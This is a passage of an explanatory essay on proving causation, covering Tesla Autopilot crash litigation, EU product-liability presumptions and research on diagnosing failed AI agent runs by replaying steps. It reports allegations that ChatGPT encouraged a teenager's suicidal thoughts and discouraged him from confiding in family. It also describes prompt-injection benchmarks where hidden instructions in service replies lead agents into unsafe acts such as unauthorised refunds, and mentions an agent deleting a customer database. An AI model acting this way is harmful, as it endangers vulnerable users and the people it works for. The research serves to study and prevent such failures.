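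Moore also argued that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. He based this on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Judge Bloom agreed with Tesla that these were not a study but admitted the opinion because experts may rely on experience. She noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension. She excluded Moore's opinion that better training would have reduced the risk, because he had not explained what the training should have included or why it would have helped.

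Leaving aside any deterrent effect, the three-strikeout rule would have prevented the crash only if both claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 58% chance that Autopilot would have been off and, purely for illustration, a 70% chance that McGee would then have avoided the crash. The rule would then have had about a 41% chance of preventing it. A jury that considered each claim separately would find each more likely than not, even though the chance that both are true is below 50%.

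### Warnings and automatic braking

Automatic braking depends least on how McGee would have reacted, and its effect can be roughly calculated from the recovered data. At one point the car detected the stop sign about 200 feet ahead. Measurements from a re-creation by Tesla's expert put the Tahoe roughly 140 feet beyond the sign. At 62 mph, the car would cover those 340 feet in about 3.7 seconds. Full braking on a dry road would stop it in about 160 feet, so if it had braked at that point, it would have stopped before the sign. A loud warning would have given McGee about two seconds to look up and brake, which might not have been enough for a full stop but would probably have reduced the impact.

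Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 would have braked in those conditions. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. In the most realistic tests, a robot drove each car at night towards the side of a black Tahoe that stood behind replica road signs and a flashing red light. According to Tesla, the tests showed that none of the cars could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The judge admitted the night-time tests but excluded a set of daylight tests in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph, because those conditions were too different from the crash.

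Harrington's tests are good evidence that the industry had not yet solved the problem, but weaker evidence about whether a different Tesla would have stopped, because none of them used a Tesla or the detections in McGee's file. Tesla said that those detections came from a "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. It also said that braking for every object outside the lane would cause false alarms and other accidents. As with Uber's one-second delay, a design that would have saved these victims might have hurt someone else. Tesla could have estimated that risk by running the proposed braking rule on its recordings of ordinary drives and counting how often the car would have braked unnecessarily.

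### The 2023 recall as a field test

In December 2023, after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US for a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Cummings testified that the update would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would "probably" have been suspended that day.

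NHTSA soon opened a second investigation into whether the fix was adequate. In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, it said it knew of 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or drivers switching off the steering by accident.

As with Waymo's school-bus fix, failures after the update do not show whether it helped, because a crash that the new warnings prevented leaves no report. NHTSA's earlier investigation identified 467 relevant crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, or about seven a month. After the update, there were 20 crashes in just under five months, or about four a month, so the rate appears to have fallen by roughly 40%.

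We can learn almost nothing from that figure. Tesla had many more cars on the road in 2024 than in 2018, so the real improvement could be larger. But crash reports take time to arrive, and NHTSA had had years to find the earlier ones, so there may have been no improvement at all. Neither count is adjusted for miles driven with Autopilot on. In the spring of 2024 Tesla gave many US owners a free month of its more advanced Full Self-Driving software, which probably reduced Autopilot use while NHTSA was counting. Some cars may not have had the full fix either, since NHTSA noted that part of it required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

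Tesla could have run a much better test by sending the update to a random half of its cars a few months before the rest and comparing crashes per mile. Weather, traffic and reporting delays would then have affected both halves alike. But the update changed several things at once, so the test would not have isolated the effect of the suspensions. The average effect could also be a poor estimate of the effect on McGee, since suspensions matter most for the few drivers who ignore warnings as often as he did.

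### What the law asks

Courts generally distinguish factual causation from legal causation. In a separate case, *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington defined factual causation with the but-for test and described legal causation as a policy question about how far responsibility should extend. In Florida, plaintiffs must show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in their injuries, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

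*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from 1968, is the classic example of a defendant winning despite negligence. A night watchman went to a hospital after drinking tea that made him vomit. The doctor on duty did not examine him and sent word that he should go home. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent but the hospital not liable, because the staff could not have given the antidote in time even if they had admitted him at once.

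Tesla similarly argued that even if Autopilot was defective, McGee would have sped through the stop sign anyway. But the hospital in *Barnett* had medical evidence about how long a diagnosis would have taken and how quickly arsenic kills. Nobody had comparable evidence about what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole legal cause. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar claim in *March v Stramare* (1991). A trader had parked his truck in the middle of a road at night with its hazard lights on. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into it and sued. The trial judge held March 70% responsible and the trader's side 30%. An appeal court decided that March alone had caused the accident, but the High Court restored the original split. Its judges held that the but-for test cannot settle causation by itself and that common sense and value judgments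 also matter. Parking a truck in the middle of a road is dangerous because a careless driver might hit it, so it would be odd to excuse the trader because the driver who hit it was careless.

This reasoning helps the Benavides family, because a driver-monitoring system is meant for drivers who stop paying attention. But it does not solve their problem with factual causation. March could not have hit the truck if it had not been there, whereas McGee could still have hit the Tahoe without Autopilot.

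The plaintiffs' choice of test for a design defect determines how precisely they must describe a better design. Under the risk-utility test, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Florida also accepts the consumer-expectation test, which does not require an alternative design. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The judge therefore let Cummings testify that the car should have warned or braked, even though she could not say how Tesla should have built such a system.

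The consumer-expectation test is fair to injured people who have no access to a company's engineering. But it makes the counterfactual vaguer, because "a car that performs as people expect" could warn McGee ten seconds or one second before the intersection. Only the earlier warning would reliably have saved the victims.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages (WLRN, 2025). According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

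The 33% is a share of fault, not the probability that a better design would have prevented the crash. Two causes can each be necessary for an accident, as the driver and Uber's software were in Tempe, and a jury can still divide the blame in any proportion. The split can matter more to the outcome of a lawsuit than the evidence on causation. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had been the plaintiff, he would have recovered nothing in most states with the same split.

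Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that she had refused, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026, several business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes the brief as opposing a duty to adopt non-standard features and lists the appeal as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) concentrates on the $200 million in punitive damages and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

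On causation, the appeals court will mainly decide whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence it heard. This standard requires less evidence than an engineer would want before concluding that one of the proposed changes would have worked. If Tesla loses the appeal, other manufacturers will learn that juries may blame them for a crash even when the driver was distracted, but not which change would have saved Benavides.

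### When a European court presumes the link

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, people harmed by complex products do not always have to prove causation in full. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The person suing must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 lists situations in which the court must presume part of this.

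The broadest presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", even after the company has disclosed its evidence. She must also show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever part she could not prove. The directive's introduction gives the example of a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to explain how the system's features make her case harder to prove.

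How much this helps will vary by country. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts "likely" makes proof significantly easier. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may add little there.

Two other presumptions would have been relevant in a case like Benavides. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, which would give a manufacturer a strong reason to search its servers carefully. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A crash in which the driver was not watching the road is fairly typical of poor driver monitoring.

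The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can dispute that proof was excessively difficult, for instance by showing that the logs it handed over were easy to interpret. It can also try to prove that the harm would have happened anyway, as the hospital did in *Barnett*. Tesla would presumably point to McGee's admissions and the drivers who run that stop sign without Autopilot. That evidence shows that he could have crashed without the defect, but a court might well want proof that he probably would have. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party such as McGee contributed to the damage.

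The presumption for complex cases makes sense when the difficulty lies inside a learned model, because the company is better placed than the victim to investigate. It fits Benavides less well. The plaintiffs eventually had good evidence of what the car did, and the hardest part was predicting the driver's behaviour, which Tesla was hardly better placed to do than they were.

### A death after months of conversation

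In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They had found months of his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one stepped in. The parents argue that a safer design would have ended such conversations and alerted someone.

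OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Like Tesla, OpenAI denies that its product was the cause and points to what the user did.

The record here is in one respect much better than McGee's, because a chat log can contain every word that both sides wrote, while the car recorded McGee's hands on the wheel but not what he was looking at. Engineers could give the conversation up to any message to a model with stronger safeguards, and repeat this hundreds of times to measure how often that model would have stopped or directed the user to a crisis line. They would need to include the whole history up to that message, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards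 can become less reliable in long conversations.

But this is an open-loop replay, so it cannot show what Adam would have written next. He might have talked to his mother, opened another chatbot or said nothing to anyone. A second language model could play his part in a closed-loop simulation, but nobody could check its replies against what he would have written. The log also doesn't cover the hours he spent away from the screen.

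Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty by randomly assigning different safeguards to other users who seem distressed and counting how many contact a crisis line or a relative. If far more did so with the stronger safeguards, that would support the parents' case. But contacting someone does not always prevent a suicide, and a court would still have to decide whether Adam would have responded as most of those users did.

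## Failed agent runs: reading the transcript or re-running the step

When an agent fails at a long task, its developers usually have the full transcript, a more complete record than the lawyers in *Benavides* had for years, but they still have to work out which of perhaps a hundred steps caused the failure. They can read the transcript, or have a language model read it, and pick the step that looks wrong. Or they can go back to that step, change it and re-run the agent from there. Reading takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't test the counterfactual claim that changing the step would have prevented the failure.

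### The decisive step

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, tests language models on the reading task. A model receives the log of a failed run by a team of agents and has to name the agent and the step responsible. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed. This is the but-for test applied to a single step, but nobody replaced any actions to create the labels. Several people read each log, judged what a correct action would have led to, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

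*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts 126 short runs of at most ten turns and 58 long ones, which average 52 turns and go up to 130. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first models named the right step in only 25.5% of the short runs and 8.8% of the long ones. *RAFFLES* (2025), a method in which a model repeatedly reviews its own diagnosis, later raised these rates to 51.6% and 27.6%.

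Some of the low scores were due to doubtful labels in the benchmark. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the runs and found the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label 7% of the time on those 14 and 53% of the time on the other 15. In nine of the doubtful runs, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. If one correct attempt would have been enough, each mistake passes the but-for test, like the three failed safeguards in Tempe, and choosing the earliest is only a convention.

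In five runs the fault lay between two agents. In one of these, the coordinating agent told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, some of which also had the other problems, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that assume a single root cause.

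### Breaking a successful run on purpose

*Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, gets its labels from an intervention. Its developers took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on the benchmark, explains that the developers kept a run only if the injected error turned success into failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks, with 18 kinds of error.

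These labels are much better evidence of causation than the old ones, but some can still be wrong by chance. Suppose that 10% of runs would fail if the agent continued from the chosen step without an injected error. Then about 10% of harmless injections would also end in failure and pass the filter, and those runs would be labeled with a step that didn't cause the failure. Continuing each run several times without the error would show how common this is.

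Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 of the runs, all by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. On the video tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 59.8%, below the 63.3% it would have got by always naming the last step. Yet *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out all the benchmark's single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

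Scores near 100% may have little to do with diagnosis. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of each step separately. It found the injected error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another agent. The words that counted most were ordinary ones such as "already", "so" and "now". ALFAgent's runs contain an even easier clue. The developers inject an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and when the agent resumes, its later steps contain no written reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

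Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both learned this shortcut. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

So do injected errors resemble natural ones? The best evidence comes from AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both.

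| Method | Injected errors found (of 108) | Natural errors found (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reading everything so far | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Overall the two methods tie at 82 out of 163, but this is a coincidence of how many injected and natural failures the set contains. All the coding failures in the set are injected, so the difference between injected and natural failures could partly be a difference between coding and other tasks. Xu and Gao therefore ran a second experiment on 468 failures from tool-using tasks alone. There, the words of a turn helped to find injected errors beyond what its position, length and format showed, but did not help to find natural ones.

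Injected errors thus seem to leave traces in the text that natural errors don't. Xu and Gao could not tell whether these traces come from the injection itself or whether the injected mistakes are simply stated more plainly. In either case, a high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a model can diagnose the failure an engineer is investigating. Here too, exchangeability requires that the runs in the experiment resemble the run that failed.

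### Cause and coincidence

Suppose the engineer with the deleted customer database reads a hundred failed transcripts and finds that the agent skipped a check in sixty of them. If the agent also skipped it in sixty of a hundred successful transcripts, the comparison gives her no evidence that skipping the check caused the failures. Many studies of failed agents don't examine successful runs. In one well-known taxonomy of agent failures that did, missing verification was frequent in successful runs too.

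Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps, but harder jobs could still explain a difference between them, as with the missing confirmation step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no label assigned by reading a finished transcript can separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, because a transcript records only what happened.

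ActBench is a collection of 24,000 agent runs that tests whether hidden instructions can make an agent act unsafely. The instructions can reach the agent in, for example, a reply from an online service or a file on the computer. In one analysis of ActBench, 84.9% of the 9,199 runs in which the attack succeeded involved a service reply. A developer who saw only that figure might decide to spend the security budget on service replies.

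But the benchmark's designers had put most of the attacks in service replies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify 266 of the 300 pairs of tasks, and 225 of these, or 84.6%, used service replies. If the channel made no difference, about 84.6% of the successful attacks would still come through it. After the researchers adjusted for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high through service replies as through other channels, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The true effect on the odds could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a third to a doubling, including no effect.

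Dividing successes by exposures would not fix the analysis, because missing cases could distort the rate. The researchers could identify when the agent first saw the hidden instruction in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others. A direct test would put the same hidden instruction into the same task through each channel in turn and count the successes.

Researchers mostly do not re-run a corrected step to see whether the outcome changes, even though they know the definition requires it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention AgentLocate, a 2026 method that defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would flip the outcome, but has a model estimate this from the log. They also had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

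*Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a middle way between reading the transcript and re-running the step. It gives the judging model a copy of the computer on which it can execute code and run tests. When classifying failures on software tasks, its best version came close to the level of agreement between people (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Running a test can establish that a piece of code is wrong, but not that the error caused the failure, because the agent might have failed even with correct code.

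### Editing a step and resuming

DoVer, the method that Ma and colleagues built after finding so many doubtful labels, treats a diagnosis as a guess to be tested. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step.
3. It writes a correction to the coordinating agent's plan or instructions at that step.
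4. The system restores the run to that point, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue, three times in all.

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs and still make little progress. In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, so telling it to do so changed nothing.

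| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Many cases were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the correction. One correction required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the cases that had been inconclusive.

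The validated column is harder to interpret. The researchers compared DoVer with two methods that try to improve the finished answer, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. That comparison doesn't measure how often the agents would have succeeded after resuming from the same step without a correction. The rate could be substantial on easy tasks. On GSMPlus, a set of maths problems, the agents had solved 91% at the first attempt, and DoVer's corrections rescued 49% of the attempts it edited. Failed problems are harder than average, but a second try alone would probably have been enough for some of those rescues. On AssistantBench the agents had solved only two of 28 tasks, so luck is a less likely explanation for the 17.6% of corrected runs that succeeded there.

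A correction can also succeed even if the diagnosis is wrong. A better plan may lead the agents to the answer by a route that avoids the original mistake, or it may contain a hint they would not have found.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the re-run to improve the diagnosis. The method is designed for silent failures, in which the agent finishes without an error message but gets the wrong result. It identifies a step that may be at fault, replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence in the final choice of step. On four benchmarks it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as the judge, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

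REFLECT also includes two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. If the placebo, a bland message, rescues the run as often as the real repair does, the repair's content did not matter. If the repair works equally well at another step, the diagnosis has not located the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, however, that the real repairs ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, and the controls at 0.2. Any difference in results could therefore come partly from the temperature, which running both at the same temperature would rule out.

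### The lucky flip

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run. A language model writes K small corrections for the step, and the method applies each one, redoes everything after it and checks the outcome. A step counts as causally responsible if any of its K corrections turns failure into success. K was 3 in the main experiments and 5 in some of the follow-up tests. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%.

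Blaming a step if any corrected re-run succeeds can assign blame by chance. Suppose that an unedited re-run from a certain step succeeds 20% of the time, because the agent's random choices differ between runs. If the corrections do nothing, five independent tries all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. There is therefore a 67% chance that at least one succeeds and the step gets the blame. With three tries, the chance is 49%.

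| Success rate of an unedited re-run | Any of 3 succeeds | Any of 5 succeeds | At least 2 of 3 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 10% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% | 35% |

The last column shows DoVer's rule, which is much stricter but still not strict enough when a run contains several attempts. With four attempts and a 20% rate, the chance of validating at least one diagnosis by luck is 36%. The problem grows faster under CausalFlow's rule. In a run of ten steps with the same 20% rate at each, three useless corrections per step would flag about five steps on average.

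The paper's baselines and ablations do not include unedited re-runs from the same step, so they don't show how many repairs would have happened by luck. In the baselines, the model either answers the question once or is asked to criticise and revise its answer. One ablation addresses randomness by repeating the whole procedure three times on 12 failed maths problems, and it repaired 7, 8 and 6 of them. That shows the repair rate is fairly stable, but a rate produced by luck would be stable too.

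The paper's own figures allow a rough check of whether luck could explain the successful corrections. In a follow-up test on programming tasks with five corrections per step, 82 of 141 steps (58%) had two or more successful corrections. If each correction had a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, we would expect about 26% of steps to reach two. A chance of about 35% would be enough to explain the result, and that rate is plausible because asking the model to criticise and rewrite its program rescued 80% of the failures.

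On the maths problems, 615 of 825 steps from 100 failed runs had two or more successful corrections, or about six steps per run. This raises a different doubt, because if changing almost any step rescues the run, the method has not identified the one that went wrong.

The researchers re-ran only the programming tasks, which account for 488 of the 1,299 failures and a minority of the benchmarks. For the maths and web-search tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so those results can be wrong because of the model's errors rather than chance variation between runs. Reviewers checked 30 repairs from each of the two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge, but on one benchmark they could not judge eight of the 30.

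The researchers also showed the right answer to the model that wrote the corrections, and told it not to use the answer directly. This resembles the briefing that the pilots received in Toulouse. When the researchers withheld the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions. The share barely changed on the maths problems and rose slightly on the programming tasks.

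Bonagiri and colleagues report a precision score of between 68% and 84% for their causal claims. By their definition, a flagged step counts as correct if at least one correction flipped the outcome, but that is also the condition for flagging it, so the score should always be 100%. The lower figures suggest that the calculation differed from the definition, perhaps because some flips did not happen again on a second test. Either way, we can't tell from the score whether the flagged step caused the failure.

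### What the control runs would look like

The basic control is to resume the run from the same step without the edit, as many times as with it, and compare the two success rates. The comparison should use the share of tries that succeed, not the best of several tries, because the chance of getting at least one lucky success grows with every extra try, while the expected share does not.

Suppose the unedited run succeeds 20% of the time and the corrected one 60%. The failure rates are 80% and 40%, and the formula for the probability of necessity gives a range from 50% to 75%. An engineer would need about 23 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an improvement from 20% to 30%, she would need nearly 300 of each. With three or five runs, she could detect only very large effects.

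The investigator should add a placebo edit, such as the same step in different words, and try the real correction at a step she believes did not cause the failure. If she tests many steps, she should repeat the most promising result with fresh runs, because the best of many results will look stronger than it is. Whoever writes the correction should not see the answer.

Sometimes the controls show that no particular step caused the failure. *Before the Fall* describes a method that compares the chance of failure from some point in a run with the chance from the beginning. Its developers applied it to 25 natural failures by small models doing office tasks such as calendars and refunds. A person asked to name the decisive step would have had to name one in all 25 runs, but the method found a point by which failure had become distinctly more likely in only 13. Five runs were failures from the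 start, which means the model probably could not do the task, and seven gave unstable results.

### Redrawing the same decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) includes the unedited re-run in its method. Shah returns to a step and lets the same model decide again from the same context, without any correction. He repeats this many times and reports how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval.

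His example is a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The agent had already made the decision before the step that issued the refund, though a reader might blame that step.

Suppose the agent refunds the customer in 60% of runs when it decides again at the second step. Re-running from the first step, a harmless order lookup, also gives 60%, because the agent then makes the second-step decision again. The lookup therefore seems to matter as much as the decision. Re-running from the third step or later always ends in a refund. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference, which here is the second. He calls this the point of commitment.

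The rule is sensible, but whether an effect is "detectable" depends on the number of re-runs. If re-running a late step would rescue the agent's run 2% of the time, 20 re-runs will usually miss the effect. Several thousand will detect it, and the rule will then place the blame on that step. Setting a minimum effect in advance and ignoring anything smaller would be better.

Re-running a step also identifies only choices that could have gone differently. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction every time, every re-run ends in a refund and no step stands out, even though removing the message would have prevented the loss. For such cases, Shah's tool can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model, but the engineer has to know which to try.

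Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this on a small artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two separate steps both go wrong, as they did in the run under study. The expected total he gives implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome then depends on which steps the analyst keeps as they happened:

| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of a bad outcome |
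|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| First only | 30% |
| Second only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Testing the steps one at a time and adding the results exaggerates their combined effect, because re-running from the first step also redraws the second. Re-running from the first step lowers the chance of failure by 91 percentage points, and redrawing only the second lowers it by 70. These add up to 161 points, but the largest possible drop is 100.

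Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 91 points fairly between the two steps. The analyst adds the steps in both orders and averages each step's contribution. The step added first raises the chance of failure by 21 points, from 9% to 30%, and the step added second raises it by 70 points, from 30% to 100%, so each step averages 45.5 points. Shah's program, which estimates these values from random samples, gave 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for a third step that did not contribute to the failure.

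These Shapley shares divide responsibility for the failure, as the jury's 33% for Tesla did. They are not probabilities of necessity, which an engineer needs when choosing a repair. If the agent redraws only the first step and the second mistake stays in place, the run avoids the failure 70% of the time, so correcting either step would probably have prevented it.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a related method for teams of agents. C3 keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's message, samples alternative messages from that agent and compares what follows. This could help with the cases in Who&When where two agents shared the fault, because it tests each agent's contribution separately.

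Of the four methods, Causal Agent Replay addresses the best question but has the least evidence behind it. Shah checked its estimates only on artificial models with known answers. This is a necessary first test, which methods validated on human labels cannot offer, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents with long transcripts. The demonstrations also use simulated tools that give repeatable results, because a real refund can't be undone for another try. All four methods rely on the restored run starting from the same state as the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of them reports a measured rate of agreement between the two.

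## Restored agent runs that do not repeat the original

Re-running a failed agent from the middle of its run is informative only if the restored copy would behave like the original if nobody changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that confirming the copy contains the same data is not enough to establish this, even for a simple agent with no language model. An exact repeat is even harder to get from an agent that uses a language model.

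### Twenty-four saved states

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in the missing entries of a grid by calling tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a fixed script that already had the right answers, so the agent's decisions could not vary. The only remaining randomness came from the tools, which failed in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in another. After a failed call, the script tried again, up to ten times per entry.

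They saved the state at 24 points, a third or two thirds of the way through tasks from six domains. To check a saved state, they restored five copies and compared their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data that change if any part of the data changes. With tool failures switched off, every state they tried passed this check. When they altered a single field, the check detected the change all 45 times.

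They then switched the failures on and compared the restored copies with the live run, which had continued from the same point. Every process started from the same seed, the number that determines the sequence of random numbers. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the runs differed.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs from the beginning | 0 | 0 |
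| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |

The saved state did not include the position in the random number sequence. Suppose the live run had used 40 random numbers before the snapshot, so its next tool call used the 41st. A copy restored into a new process with the same seed started again from the first number. All five copies did this, so they agreed perfectly with one another but used the wrong random numbers.

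The restored copies were only slightly closer to the live run than runs with fresh randomness would have been. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that such runs would differ from the live one in about 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. The restored copies differed in 38% and 83% of states, respectively.

Testing the snapshot method by comparing copies with one another would have missed the fault, because the copies all matched. Detecting it required comparing them with a separate reference, either the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps from the beginning. The rebuilt states matched the live run in all 24 cases.

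Final scores would not have revealed the problem either, because they were the same in every comparison. That is expected, since the script retried until a call succeeded, and even at the higher failure rate the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. A language model might react to a failed call by choosing another tool or giving up, which could change its final result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often that happens, so the 9 and 20 states show that the restoring method was unfaithful, but not how often it would lead an investigator to blame the wrong step.

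A second environment, a set of simulated phone and office apps called AppWorld, had a different fault. Copying the saved files back had no effect because the program kept using the old databases in its memory. It gave no error message, and the researchers noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. When they cleared the memory before restoring the files, all 25 copies from five short tasks matched. Both faults were in snapshot tools the researchers had built themselves, and other developers who build their own could easily make similar mistakes.

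### Which claims need an exact replay

In an exact replay, the restored run repeats every step of the original if nothing has changed. A weaker kind of replay matches the original only in distribution, meaning that single runs may differ but each outcome is as likely as it was in the original.

The engineer whose customer database was deleted might claim that, when restored to a certain step, the agent deletes the wrong database in 60% of runs, and that a confirmation step lowers this to 12%. To support this claim, she only needs restored runs that match the original setup in distribution. To claim that the confirmation step would have saved the database in the original run, with the same random outcomes, she needs an exact replay, because failure rates alone can only bound the probability that it would have.

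Even when restored runs need not repeat the original, each copy needs a different random seed. If the engineer restores a hundred copies with the same seed, and the tools are the only source of randomness, she gets the same run a hundred times. An exact replay instead needs the original random sequence and the run's position in it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains a failure by re-running an agent should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with the original. The investigator sets the required rate in advance. To test for an exact replay, she compares runs step by step under the same random numbers. To test for a match in distribution, she chooses a measure, such as the failure rate, and shows that restored and reference runs differ on it by less than a stated margin.

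Certificates can take many runs. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, an investigator would need about 300 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Showing that two distributions match within a margin takes even more runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate, for a design they have not yet run, that showing two success rates are within five percentage points of each other would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs of runs.

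A certificate also applies only to the unedited run. Suppose the engineer goes back to a late step and removes an earlier mistake from the agent's history, such as a note that mislabelled the customer database. If the agent had also written the wrong label into a configuration file, the file still contains it, so she is testing only the effect of the mistake in the agent's history. To test the effect of the whole mistake, she has to restart from before it happened or correct the file as well.

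### Why a hosted model does not repeat itself

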